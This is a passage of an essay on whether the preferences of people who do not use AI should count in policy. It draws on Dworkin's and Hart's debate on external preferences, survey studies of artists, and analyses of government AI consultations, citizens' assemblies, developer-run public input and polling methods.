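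His wish is an external preference, meaning a preference about what other people do or receive, whereas a personal preference is about one's own life. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A person can have both kinds about the same policy. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant might support the policy because it improves his chances of getting in, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

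### Dworkin's argument

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin addresses utilitarians who think a government should satisfy as many of its citizens' preferences as it can, giving extra weight only to stronger ones. He imagines a community in which many people adore a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the government counts their wish, Sarah will get more than she otherwise would, much as if the constitution had given her preferences extra weight. If people despised her and the government counted that, she would get less.

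Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A government must treat its citizens as equals.

Premise 2: A government that decides by adding up preferences treats people as equals only if the weight of each person's plans for her own life doesn't depend on what others think of her or her plans.

Premise 3: Counting external preferences makes that weight depend on what others think.

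Conclusion: A government that decides by adding up preferences should leave out external ones, including the retired man's wish to ban AI companions.

Suppose 100 people in a town use AI companions and would each lose 5 points of satisfaction if the town banned them. Another 300 people disapprove of the companions and would each gain 2 points from a ban. The ban wins by 600 points to 500, although its supporters' own lives would not change. If the town counts only people's preferences about their own lives, the ban loses by 500 to 0.

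Dworkin would protect the widow with what he calls a right to moral independence. Under this right, nobody should lose a liberty just because officials or fellow citizens think her view of how to live is ignoble or wrong. The government could still ban companions if, for example, they made users violent, but it couldn't base a ban on the majority's disgust.

### Whether it is double counting

In 1977, Dworkin called counting external preferences "a form of double counting". The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this in *Between Utility and Rights*, a 1979 essay in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). If some people want a swimming pool and their neighbours, who don't swim, support them, each person's preference is counted once. Ignoring the neighbours would be undercounting, which Hart considered just as bad as double counting. By the same reasoning, each of the 300 opponents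 in the town with the AI companions is counted once.

Dworkin replied that preferences don't work like votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's benefit instead of her own has used up her vote, and could complain if officials threw it away. But in a sum of preferences, a person who adds a wish about Sarah's life gives up nothing, because her wishes about her own life still count in full. The 300 opponents therefore keep all their influence over their own lives and gain some over how the widow spends her evenings.

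This is a fair answer about adding up preferences, but it makes the argument less relevant to elections. In a referendum on AI companions, the retired man has only one vote, even if he uses it to influence how other people live.

Dworkin also said that "double counting" only summarized his argument, which is about consistency. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences matter equally. If a Nazi wants Jews' preferences to count for less, the utilitarian must regard that view as false and oppose it, so he can't also try to satisfy it as he would a taste for poetry. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) doubts that this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won because of a utilitarian calculation, that would undermine his claim that his own theory was true. Chang agrees that "contradiction" may be too strong a word, but finds it awkward for a government to satisfy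 opinions it considers false simply because they are popular.

Even so, the retired man isn't much like the Nazi, because he may think that the widow matters as much as anyone and that her companion is bad for her. Hart argued that majorities in general can override a way of life they consider mistaken while recognising the equal worth of the people who live it, and may even act out of concern for them. The message to the losing side might simply be "You and your supporters are too few." Dworkin answered that the message depends on the justification. A ban that protects people from violence implies that the widow's interests lost to weightier ones, whereas a ban that needs the majority's disgust to succeed implies that she must give something up because others find her life disgusting. Dworkin seems right about disgust, but his answer doesn't settle how to treat objections based on concern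 for the widow.

Hart thought liberties needed a different defence. On Dworkin's account, people have a right to a liberty only where prejudice threatens it, so they would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant. Hart would protect freedom of worship and sexual freedom because of how much they matter in a person's life, whatever the neighbours think. Whether adults should be free to have AI companions would then depend partly on how important companions are to them. The widow might have a strong case, and someone who tried a companion once out of curiosity would have a weaker one. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended another alternative, which is to exclude moralistic preferences because acting on them takes away people's control over their own lives.

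### Political views about other people's lives

Many respectable political views are external preferences. People who never expect to need housing aid vote to fund it, and people without children support schools. Hart's example was England's legalisation of sex between men in 1967. Heterosexual liberals with nothing to gain personally may well have decided the outcome. If external preferences shouldn't count, theirs apparently shouldn't have counted either.

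Dworkin replied that citizens are free to campaign and vote for whatever they think is just, including welfare, foreign aid and conservation for later generations. He objects to treating a view's popularity as a reason for it. The liberals of the 1960s argued that the law was unjust, not that it should change because many people wanted it to. Their case would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed.

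The same reply allows the retired man back into the debate if he makes claims that officials can check against evidence, such as that companies design companions to keep lonely people talking, or that users gradually give up their friends. Such a claim can be true even if he is the only person in the state who believes it. If he says only that he and most of his neighbours dislike the idea, on Dworkin's view he has given officials no reason to act. Officials owe the man an answer, but the number of people who agree with him doesn't strengthen his case.

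A legislature might find this hard to apply, because it has to decide even when people disagree about the evidence, and it usually does so by voting. Dworkin's argument is about which reasons legislators should act on, and it doesn't justify taking away the man's vote.

### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. Under this principle, a government may argue with the widow about her companion, but it may not take the companion away for her own good. The principle rules out some well-meant interference as well as hostile interference.

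How much the harm principle rules out depends on what counts as harm, as Dworkin points out in discussing a British committee on obscenity. If harm means only injury to people, their property or their finances, the principle would forbid many ordinary laws, such as limits on building along the coast. If harm includes distress, the principle forbids hardly anything, because almost anything a democracy might ban upsets someone. If harm includes damage to the general culture, people who want a ban will say that this is what worries them. A non-user who fears that AI companions will make people worse at living with one another is making that kind of claim.

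Claims about culture sometimes turn out to be claims about harm to particular people. *Pornography* (2015) argues that Dworkin's reasoning helps to justify the prohibition he opposed if the objection to pornography is that it subordinates women rather than that it is immoral. Someone could object in the same way to AI companions that play obedient girlfriends. If using them led men to treat real women worse, a woman who has never used one could want restrictions for her own sake, but she would need evidence that this happens.

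Concern for users can also justify some regulation without overruling them. The economist John Harsanyi, whose view Chang discusses, distinguished what people choose from what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. The American users who told Rainie and Anderson that they were growing overly dependent on chatbots might well want, on reflection, a rule against designs that make an AI companion hard to leave. It is much harder to believe that all adult users would, on reflection, want a complete ban.

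### Filtering preferences

Robert Goodin proposed filtering out some preferences before they enter a decision. In *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986 (Goodin, 2010), he observes that a theory based only on satisfaction can't distinguish between the satisfaction a starving person gets from food and the satisfaction he gets from indulging his sadism. According to Chang, Goodin thinks the decision process itself can provide the reason for filtering, because a government that chooses to add up everyone's preferences has already committed itself to a view about which ones can count.

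Chang would exclude fewer preferences than Dworkin. In 1977, Dworkin wanted to leave out even some preferences about a person's own life if they depended on a moral or political view, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others could have more. Chang objects that a government following this rule would have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, since it would ignore the satisfaction they get from it. He would exclude moral views only when people want to impose them on others. The difference could affect non-users who refuse AI on principle, such as an illustrator who won't use an image generator because she thinks it exploits other artists. Chang would count her wish to work without AI because it concerns her own work, while Dworkin's 1977 rule might exclude it because her reason is moral.

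Any filter needs someone to decide which preferences are external, and people can rephrase external preferences to sound personal. The retired man could say he wants to live in a state without AI companions, which sounds like a wish about his own life. Chang notes that if getting one's way about other people counts as a personal good, every external preference becomes personal.

Even honest people often can't say clearly why they object to something. Someone who objects to pornographic posters on her street may dislike the look of them, worry about her children and resent what her neighbours are getting away with. Dworkin doubts that anyone could separate these motives, even in themselves. He would therefore allow a restriction based on mixed motives only if the people it restricts would not consider it seriously damaging. For example, a town might make pornography shops move to certain districts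 if their customers needn't travel much further than people shopping for stereos. By this standard, a town could probably keep advertisements for AI companions off its buses, but it couldn't ban the companions themselves, because some users would consider that a serious loss.

*Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (Segal and Zhou, 2026) explores an alternative to filtering. People may refuse to give any weight to a preference they think is wrong, but still compromise with others who also think it wrong but believe society should accept it. In the town, opponents of companions might compromise with neighbours who share their distaste but would let the widow keep her companion, even if they would not compromise with the widow herself.

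### When other people's AI use changes a non-user's options

People who want to restrict others' AI use may be concerned about their own lives. One way to tell is to ask whether a non-user would still want the restriction if her own options went back to what they were. The retired man would want a ban on AI companions as much as before, since his options never changed. A student who writes her own essays might answer differently if her school gives top grades only to the best fifth of each class. If several classmates start using AI, with the school's permission, her grade may fall although her work is as good as ever. She might want the school to forbid AI, but if it marked everyone against a fixed standard instead, she might no longer care how the others wrote their essays.

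| What other people do | What changes for the non-user | What could help without a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colleagues work faster with AI | Her employer shortens her deadlines | Deadlines that allow for work without AI |
| Classmates write essays with AI | She falls in the class ranking | Marking against a fixed standard |
| Clients generate pictures instead of buying them | She loses commissions | Labels on AI pictures, or payment when companies train AI on her work |
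| Customers use a bank's chatbot | The bank closes its staffed counter | A counter that stays open |

Some artists are already under this kind of pressure. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, 85% of whom never used generative AI in their work. About a third said bosses or clients encouraged them to use it, and about as many said bosses or clients discouraged it. A third had seen deadlines shorten, while 65% had noticed no change. One artist's former boss said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai".

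Eighty percent of the artists believed they were competing with generative AI, 90% said that it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 54% said that it had reduced their income. Jiang and colleagues recruited partly through the first author's contacts and told people that the survey was about effects on the workplace, which probably attracted artists with complaints. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to artists in general, but they show that for many of these non-users, the issue is their own work. Some also faced suspicion, and one artist who didn't use AI had begun recording how she made most of her pieces in case someone accused her of using it. Reliable labels on AI pictures might spare her the trouble without stopping other people from making such pictures.

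Lost commissions are the hardest case in the table, because neither labels nor payments would bring back a client who is happy with a generated picture. An illustrator who wants to stop clients from using image generators may therefore have a personal preference that only a restriction on others would satisfy. That preference should count, but it doesn't automatically outweigh the personal preferences of others, such as a small bakery owner who wants a cheap picture of a cake and could never afford an illustrator.

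Personal preferences can also be unfair. The white applicant who supported segregation to improve his own chances was thinking only of himself, so Dworkin's distinction wouldn't exclude his preference. Hart concluded that important liberties need protection from personal preferences too, since people may want to silence a speaker who threatens their income. The illustrator and the applicant are both trying to protect their own prospects, but the illustrator's case is much better because of what each is asking for.

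Artists' objections can also combine both kinds of preference. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, eight of whom never used generative AI and six of whom rarely did. One complaint was that companies used artists' own work to train AI without their consent, which is a personal matter. Taylor and colleagues also describe refusal as collective resistance that becomes more powerful when more people join. Like a striker who wants others to stop work, an artist may therefore want her colleagues to refuse AI because their choices affect whether her own refusal achieves anything.

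Some objections remain external even though many people would sympathise with them. Keith Haring left one of his last paintings incomplete to represent lives cut short by AIDS, which later killed him. In late 2023, someone posted a version that AI had "completed", and many people were angry on behalf of Haring and others who had died. The picture didn't take away any of the objectors' own options. On Dworkin's view, the number of angry people wouldn't be a reason to forbid such pictures, but their argument about respect for the dead might be.

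### The wish that everyone should use AI

Users have external preferences too. Some think that everyone should adopt AI and that people who refuse are backward or lazy. If the retired man's disapproval shouldn't count against the widow's companion, these users' disapproval shouldn't count against his writing letters by hand. Adding up preferences, which led to the ban on companions in the invented town, could just as easily lead to compulsory AI. If 300 users each gained 2 points from knowing that everyone had adopted it, and 100 people who refuse it each lost 5 points from being forced to use it, compulsory adoption would win by 600 points to 500.

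Mill's principle also protects people who refuse AI. A government may advertise free chatbot lessons to people it thinks are falling behind, but on Mill's view it may not force them to use chatbots for their own good.

The wish for others to use AI can also be personal. A designer may want her whole team to use the same AI tool because she wastes an hour a day converting a colleague's files. If software converted them automatically, she might not mind how he worked. The boss who told employees to embrace AI presumably wanted more output, a legitimate interest for an employer. But several departments had reported that AI did some things worse, and the company still told them to use it. If the boss would insist on AI even where it made the work slower and worse, he would have to give a reason other than output.

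Non-users can put pressure on users in the same way. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors in any serious field immediately blacklist people they catch with AI art. An art director who wants human-made pictures for her own magazine has a personal preference and can reasonably refuse to buy anything else. If she also refuses to hire an illustrator because he made his daughter's birthday card with an image generator, she is penalising him for something unrelated to her magazine.

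## Non-users in public consultations and citizens' assemblies

A benefits claimant or an illustrator may have a good case for a new rule, but officials can consider it only if they hear it. Governments usually collect views on AI through open consultations, in which anyone can comment on a policy. Respondents select themselves, so people who never use AI can have far more or far less influence than their share of the population would suggest. Citizens' assemblies partly avoid this problem by choosing their members by lot. AI companies have tried versions of both methods.

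### How non-users drop out of an open consultation

Someone who has never used a chatbot may still object to software deciding whether she gets housing aid, but she can't say so in a government consultation on AI unless she hears about it. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia and found that none of the three governments made a sustained effort to reach the general public. American officials announced their consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Colombia's science ministry posted its call on social media five days before the deadline.

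Non-users also have to be able to reply to a consultation. All three governments collected replies mainly through websites, although the American one also accepted them by post and telephone. *Attention to Non-Adopters* reports interviews with 23 Americans who rarely or never use chatbots, several of whom described having a lot of trouble with websites. One had dropped out of a nursing degree because of discomfort with computers. Another had spent almost two years looking for a dentist, partly because the booking sites didn't work.

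The questions are another obstacle. The American consultation, on AI models that anyone can download, had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. A Canadian consultation asked how much "sovereign AI compute capacity" the country would need, and in what formats. The woman has a clear opinion about housing aid, but she would have to work out that it belongs under a question about building public trust in AI.

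Colombia gave people nine days to comment on its draft plan. The ministry had released the draft two days before the comment period began, but its announcement didn't link to it, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and are particularly hard on small organisations and people with full workloads at work or at home.

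If the woman does reply, an official still has to read her answer and act on it. Colombia published its final plan six days after the deadline, with much the same structure and content as the draft. Australia took five months to publish a response, which linked particular concerns to planned measures. It took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce and from an anonymous individual, so one person's point could get an answer even if few others shared it. Aaronson and Moreno still think all three governments did too little with the comments they received. Many people seem to expect this. Across the OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions from a consultation.

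Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose non-users are 40% of the population and, at each of the four stages before officials read the answers, they are 80% as likely as users to carry on. They would then be 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% as likely to send in an answer, and their share of the answers would be

(0.4 × 0.41) / (0.4 × 0.41 + 0.6) ≈ 21%

or about half their share of the population. The 80% is invented, and among people who feel strongly enough about AI, non-users could be more likely than users to carry on.

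| Consultation | Open | Replies | Ways to reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Website, plus meetings |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Online form |
| United States, downloadable models | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Website, post or telephone |
| Canada, AI strategy | 1 to 31 October 2025 | Over 11,300 | Online survey or email |

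Even Canada, which received by far the most replies, got only about one for every 3,700 residents. When so few people reply, a trade association can change the overall results by persuading a few hundred members to write.

Aaronson and Moreno sorted the respondents by type. In Colombia, 57.5% of the 73 respondents came from academia and only one was classed as a private individual. Individuals sent 36% of Australia's published submissions and 74% of the American ones. Readers can infer little about AI use from these categories, since a software engineer and a retired bus driver could both reply as individuals.

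Australia's consultation may have attracted more people with experience of automated decisions. It overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that had used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made the public more willing to respond. The government also held roundtables and an online town hall with a combined attendance of 549, more than the number of written submissions, but released no details about who attended.

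### Canada's consultation of October 2025

Canada consulted the public to prepare a new national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the industry ministry's official summary, reports over 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The consultation was the largest in the ministry's history, though participants answered fewer than six questions on average.

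Only three of the consultation's 26 questions were about safety and public trust, according to a Canadian Press report that CJME carried in January 2026. Most of the others asked how to expand research, adoption, investment or infrastructure. One asked about barriers to adoption and how government and industry could speed up "responsible uptake". People who wanted less AI could say so only in reply to questions like that one. In a February 2026 poll of 1,687 Canadians, 60% said that a law to ensure ethical and safe use of AI should be a top or very high priority for the AI minister, while 28% said the same of attracting research investment.

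Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's website lists information technology first among the sectors the department heard from, at 35%. That is a share of the 1,860 people who named their organisation's sector. The 645 who chose IT made up under 6% of all participants. About 17% of participants, or roughly 1,900 people, replied on behalf of an organisation, so the 35% probably describes organisations better than it describes the public.

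Age data are also incomplete. Of the 3,146 people who answered the question about age, 5% were 65 or over, compared with nearly a fifth of Canadians. If those respondents were typical of all participants, the consultation largely missed the age group least likely to use AI, at least in the United States.

Neither the 26 questions nor the personal details in the summary cover whether participants used AI, so readers cannot tell what share were non-users or whether non-users gave different answers.

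The ministry processed the replies with AI. It used SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that detects topics and sentiment, and language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages to ensure that at least 90% of answers were put in the right category. Parts of the published summary paraphrase or copy what the models wrote.

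The summary gives numbers for who took part but hardly any for what they thought. According to the ministry, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, but *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, notes that it isn't clear who these respondents were or how many there were. It is also unclear who raised the worries about job losses, privacy and the environment, or how many people did.

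The ministry published the answers, so BetaKit's journalists counted keywords in them. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

Keywords are weak evidence for that conclusion. Someone who wrote that privacy rules were holding back Canadian companies could have counted as mentioning a harm. Participants may also have repeated words from the questions, which include "investment", "talent" and "ethically". One question asks about the "business enabling environment", and depending on how BetaKit built its list, repeating that phrase could have added to the count for environmental harms. The even split probably does show that the ministry received a great deal of criticism as well as enthusiasm,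 which a reader could not learn from the official summary.

Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, praises the ministry for publishing the raw answers and being open about its use of AI, but she criticises the summary's conclusions. The body of the summary repeatedly mentions calls for regulation, including penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusions instead report a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy. Scassa considers these tools close to self-regulation unless a legal framework backs them up, and calls this a "rather convenient consensus" for a government that was already heading that way. However, the conclusions also mention strict liability laws, under security, so they leave out less than she suggests.

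Her colleague Michael Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, makes a similar criticism of how the ministry summarised 32 reports from its task force of experts. He asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the same reports and compared the results. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian companies. The official summary largely leaves out this disagreement. Geist's evidence covers only the experts, and he too relied on AI summaries, though anyone can check them against the published reports. If the ministry played down disagreements among the public in the same way, people with unusual objections would be the most likely to go unanswered.

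In October 2025, more than 160 academics, lawyers and organisations signed an open letter against the official process, objecting to its short deadline and to a task force they considered too close to industry. They boycotted the process and set up a People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions from January to 15 March 2026. According to the privacy group FIPA, the People's Consultation welcomed anything from the results of a neighbourhood discussion to an expert analysis. A non-user who disliked online forms could therefore have contributed by joining a discussion that someone else wrote up.

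Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the organisers sent the 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. One submission could represent a whole group, so the number of people involved is unclear, but it was probably much smaller than 11,300. The boycott may have made the official answers slightly more favourable to AI.

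### Which way the answers lean

Because it is unclear which Canadian participants used AI, even the direction of any bias in their answers is uncertain. The 645 who worked in IT presumably used AI more than most Canadians. But 272 worked in arts, entertainment and recreation, and 193 in information and cultural industries, with some overlap because people could choose several sectors. Many artists avoid generative AI, including most of those Jiang and colleagues surveyed. The boycott kept some sceptics away, but anger about AI may have led others to take part.

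Asking participants a question about AI use, copied word for word from a national survey, would have let officials compare the share of non-users with the national figure and see whether non-users raised different objections. It would not have made the participants representative.

Opponents can dominate consultations too, as they did in Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified food and its consultation on copyright and AI. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government asked whether AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, which was its preferred option. Organisations of writers, artists and musicians urged their members to reply. On the last day, newspapers ran a joint front-page campaign, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. The government received over 11,500 responses, according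 to its December 2025 progress statement. Of those who used the online survey, 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option.

Some of these respondents may have used AI. A novelist may ask a chatbot about her tax return and still object when its maker copies her books. The 88% figure is also not a measure of British opinion, since people whose income was at stake had the most reason to reply. Ministers nevertheless stopped treating the opt-out as their preferred option.

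Someone who believes people should have influence in proportion to their stakes might see this as a success, but influence also depended on being organised. Novelists and musicians have unions, famous members and access to newspapers. People who might be refused housing aid by software have just as much at stake, but few belong to any association that could tell them a consultation was open.

### Selection by lot

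Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite a large random sample of the population. They then choose members from those who accept, so that the assembly resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The invitations reach people who would never have looked for a consultation, but anyone can decline, so some self-selection remains.

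Suppose the organisers invite 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 are non-users. If 5% of users and 2% of non-users accept, the pool will contain 300 users and 80 non-users. A random draw of 100 members from that pool would include about 21 non-users. Matching the population on age and education would raise that number somewhat, because non-users tend to be older and less educated. To guarantee 40 non-users, in proportion to their share of those invited, the organisers would have to ask about AI use and reserve the seats. Those 40 would still come from the 2% who were willing to spend weekends discussing AI, and their views might differ from those of the other 98%.

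Stanford University ran a similar exercise for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in October 2023. It was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same survey before and after their discussions instead of writing joint recommendations. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. They met in small groups by video and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions.

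The polling company YouGov recruited participants from online panels that people join voluntarily, so this wasn't a true lottery. In the United States, it interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 expressed interest, 968 received an invitation, and 393 attended. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, compared with about a third of US adults even in 2024.

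Chang and colleagues describe no quota for non-users. They adjusted the results to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but not on AI use. They call the participants "highly representative", which seems too strong for a forum about chatbots, because non-users were a minority in the forum but a majority of the American public.

They did compare users with non-users, and in the United States the gaps were much wider than the 8 points on regulation in the Annenberg survey. Support for humanlike chatbots was about 20 percentage points higher among users, and support for letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romantic relationships, was 20 to 30 points higher. Perhaps the gaps were wider because these proposals concern what other people may do in private, where external preferences are likely to matter. In Brazil and Germany, users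 and non-users agreed on most proposals. In Spain, the widest gap before the event was about 15 points, again over humanlike chatbots.

After the weekend, most of the American gaps had narrowed slightly, with each group moving towards the other. But some gaps in other countries widened. At the start, Brazilian users were slightly more willing than non-users to allow chatbots that give offensive answers, provided users know about it. By the end this gap was much larger, mainly because non-users had withdrawn their support. The Spanish gap over offensive answers also widened a little. At least some non-users learned more about the subject and became more cautious.

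By the second survey, 71.3% of the American participants had used a chatbot, so nearly three in ten of the original non-users had apparently tried one. If Chang and colleagues counted these people as users in the second comparison, some of the change in the gaps came from people switching groups rather than changing their minds.

Meta also chose the subject. The 38 proposals covered matters such as chatbots' personalities and sources, in which most non-users have little at stake. They did not cover whether employers should rank applicants with AI or where data centres should go. At another forum in October 2024, nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) presents the forum as a guide to "what users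 are thinking now".

### How AI developers consult the public

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran its own exercise with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project so that the public could help write a constitution, a list of principles the company uses to train a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults voted on short statements, such as that the AI should not say racist or sexist things. Participants could add their own statements after voting on 30.

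The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have read news articles about it or discussed it with family or friends. The organisers had run a pilot without this filter and had problems with the data, even after trying other ways of explaining the subject. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023, although this meant that 42% had not.

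The filter was based on familiarity with AI rather than use, so it let in people who had rejected AI but kept out many who didn't know about it. For example, an illustrator who had read about image generators and refused to use them could take part, while a retired man who had never heard of them could not.

Huang and colleagues selected statements with a formula that gives minorities some protection. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The score of each statement was then

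score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

and a statement needed about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 95% of one group agreed but only 60% of the other did, the score was 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and the statement failed, even if the second group was much smaller. This is a form of protection against the majority rather than influence by numbers.

Non-users could benefit from such a formula if they voted like one another but differently from users. If they disagreed among themselves, the software would split them between the two groups, and they would have no special protection. The formula gave no protection to people whom the filter had removed. Participants could propose only rules for the chatbot's behavior, so someone who thought Anthropic shouldn't build it had no useful statement to add.

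Developers also learn what people want by paying them to rate chatbots' answers online. *Attention to Non-Adopters* surveyed 500 Americans in September 2025 on Prolific, which developers use to collect such ratings. Under 5% had never used a chat model. In June 2025, a Pew survey had found that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The questions differ, since someone who had used only Google's Gemini would count as a user in the Prolific survey but not in Pew's. But even when Pew asked about chatbots in general in February 2026, 51% were non-users.

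The absence of non-users affects which problems developers hear about. The researchers also surveyed 136 people who used chat models rarely or never and 94 who used them at least a few times a week. Those who rarely or never used them were over four times as likely as frequent users to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Frequent users gave higher priority to writing, creative work and technology. In interviews, people who rarely or never used chatbots described struggling with insurance policies, pensions and websites for booking appointments.

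The researchers conclude that many of these people would like to use chatbots but find new technology hard to learn. This may be less true of non-users in general. The interviewees had agreed to an hour-long video call about the subject, which people who reject AI might well have declined. Lack of interest was also the most common reason that Pew's non-users gave.

The researchers' proposals include counting non-users' ratings more heavily. That would help a little, but a developer with fewer than 25 non-users among 500 raters would be relying on very few people, all of whom work online. Recruiting through libraries, clinics or community groups would be slower but would reach people very different from those on Prolific.

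### When the consultation itself runs on AI

The pollster Alex Kohut suspects that some Canadians used AI to fill in the government's long questionnaire. Because the ministry used AI to sort the answers, he told the Canadian Press, the result could be "a robot telling a robot what to do for the policy". The number who did is unknown. But an AI user can turn a few opinions into 26 fluent answers in an evening, while a non-user has to write them all herself. Long questions and short deadlines therefore favour users more than they once did.

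AI can also lose opinions when it sorts them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using AI to summarise thousands of contributions but warns that such summaries often under-represent minority views. Canada's target of 90% accuracy would allow about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers to be miscategorised. Errors spread evenly over all kinds of answers would hardly change the summary, but errors concentrated among people who rejected the premise of a question could remove their view from it entirely.

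The ministry consulted outside experts, who suggested ways of finding "meaningful minority opinions". Staff could test for errors directly by reading a random sample of the answers and publishing the error rate separately for those that opposed AI. Publishing how many people made each point would also help readers see whether the conclusions left out a common objection.

Some people will object to having AI process their responses. A student who refuses AI on ethical grounds might not want four companies' models to process her objection, but her only alternative would be to stay silent. A government could let participants ask for a human reader. This would cost little if few people asked, and if many did, officials would learn something about public trust in the process.

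Chatbots could take the place of other participants in a discussion. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, most about a policy topic and the rest about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including 34 from the Meta forum. On average, the policy conversations shifted people's views in similar directions to the original polls.

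However, unlike the original polls, the chatbots did not bring participants' opinions closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots may be too ready to agree with people, though they did not test this. They recruited through Prolific, so their results are weak evidence of how non-users would respond. In the Meta forum, users and non-users could hear each other's reasons directly, which they can't do in a private conversation with a chatbot.

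Enríquez, Pei and Pentland point out that AI can also lower barriers, for example by translating a debate, simplifying its language or helping people put a view into words. Non-users could benefit if someone else operated the software for them. A librarian could ask the 70-year-old woman what worries her about housing aid and use AI to match her answer to the right question. The student who refuses AI would need a paper form and a person to read it.

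## Non-users in the polls that shape policy

Opinion polls can include people who would never come across a government consultation on AI, because pollsters contact them directly. In a good poll, these people have roughly the same chance of being invited as software engineers, so polls are usually a better guide than consultations to what the public thinks. But the weight that non-users get in the published figure still depends on how the pollster finds people and what it does with their answers.

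### Finding people who do not use AI

Careful American pollsters invite people at randomly chosen home addresses to join a panel that answers repeated surveys. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how the survey company SSRS built Annenberg's panel this way. To get enough people who had not finished high school, SSRS targeted households where it expected to find them and paid extra to members with no more than a high school education. This should help include non-users, who tend to have less education. However, members had to be US citizens, so Annenberg's results leave out the views of non-citizens, although AI laws bind them too.

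Most people whom pollsters approach never answer. In a July poll by AP-NORC, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, about 24.9% of the households that NORC approached had joined its panel, and 29.7% of the members it invited to the survey completed it (*Survey Methodology*, 2026). The overall response rate was therefore about 7.4% (0.249 × 0.297). The equivalent rate for the February survey by Pew Research Center (2026) was 3%.

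A low response rate biases a poll mainly when the people who answer think differently from the people who don't, which may be the case with AI. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), people who said they would probably join a survey panel that combined humans and AI scored 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, and those who said they probably wouldn't scored 3.13. An ordinary panel doesn't ask its members to work with AI, so the bias there is probably smaller.

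A German comparison suggests that bad recruitment distorts estimates of AI use more than estimates of opinion. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) used 2023 data to compare 1,768 people who had joined a panel through Facebook and Instagram advertisements with 800 people from a random sample. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common in the advertisement group. Across all the possible answers about ChatGPT use, that group's percentages differed from the random sample's by an average of 37% in relative terms, compared with 15% for four statements about the merits and dangers of AI.

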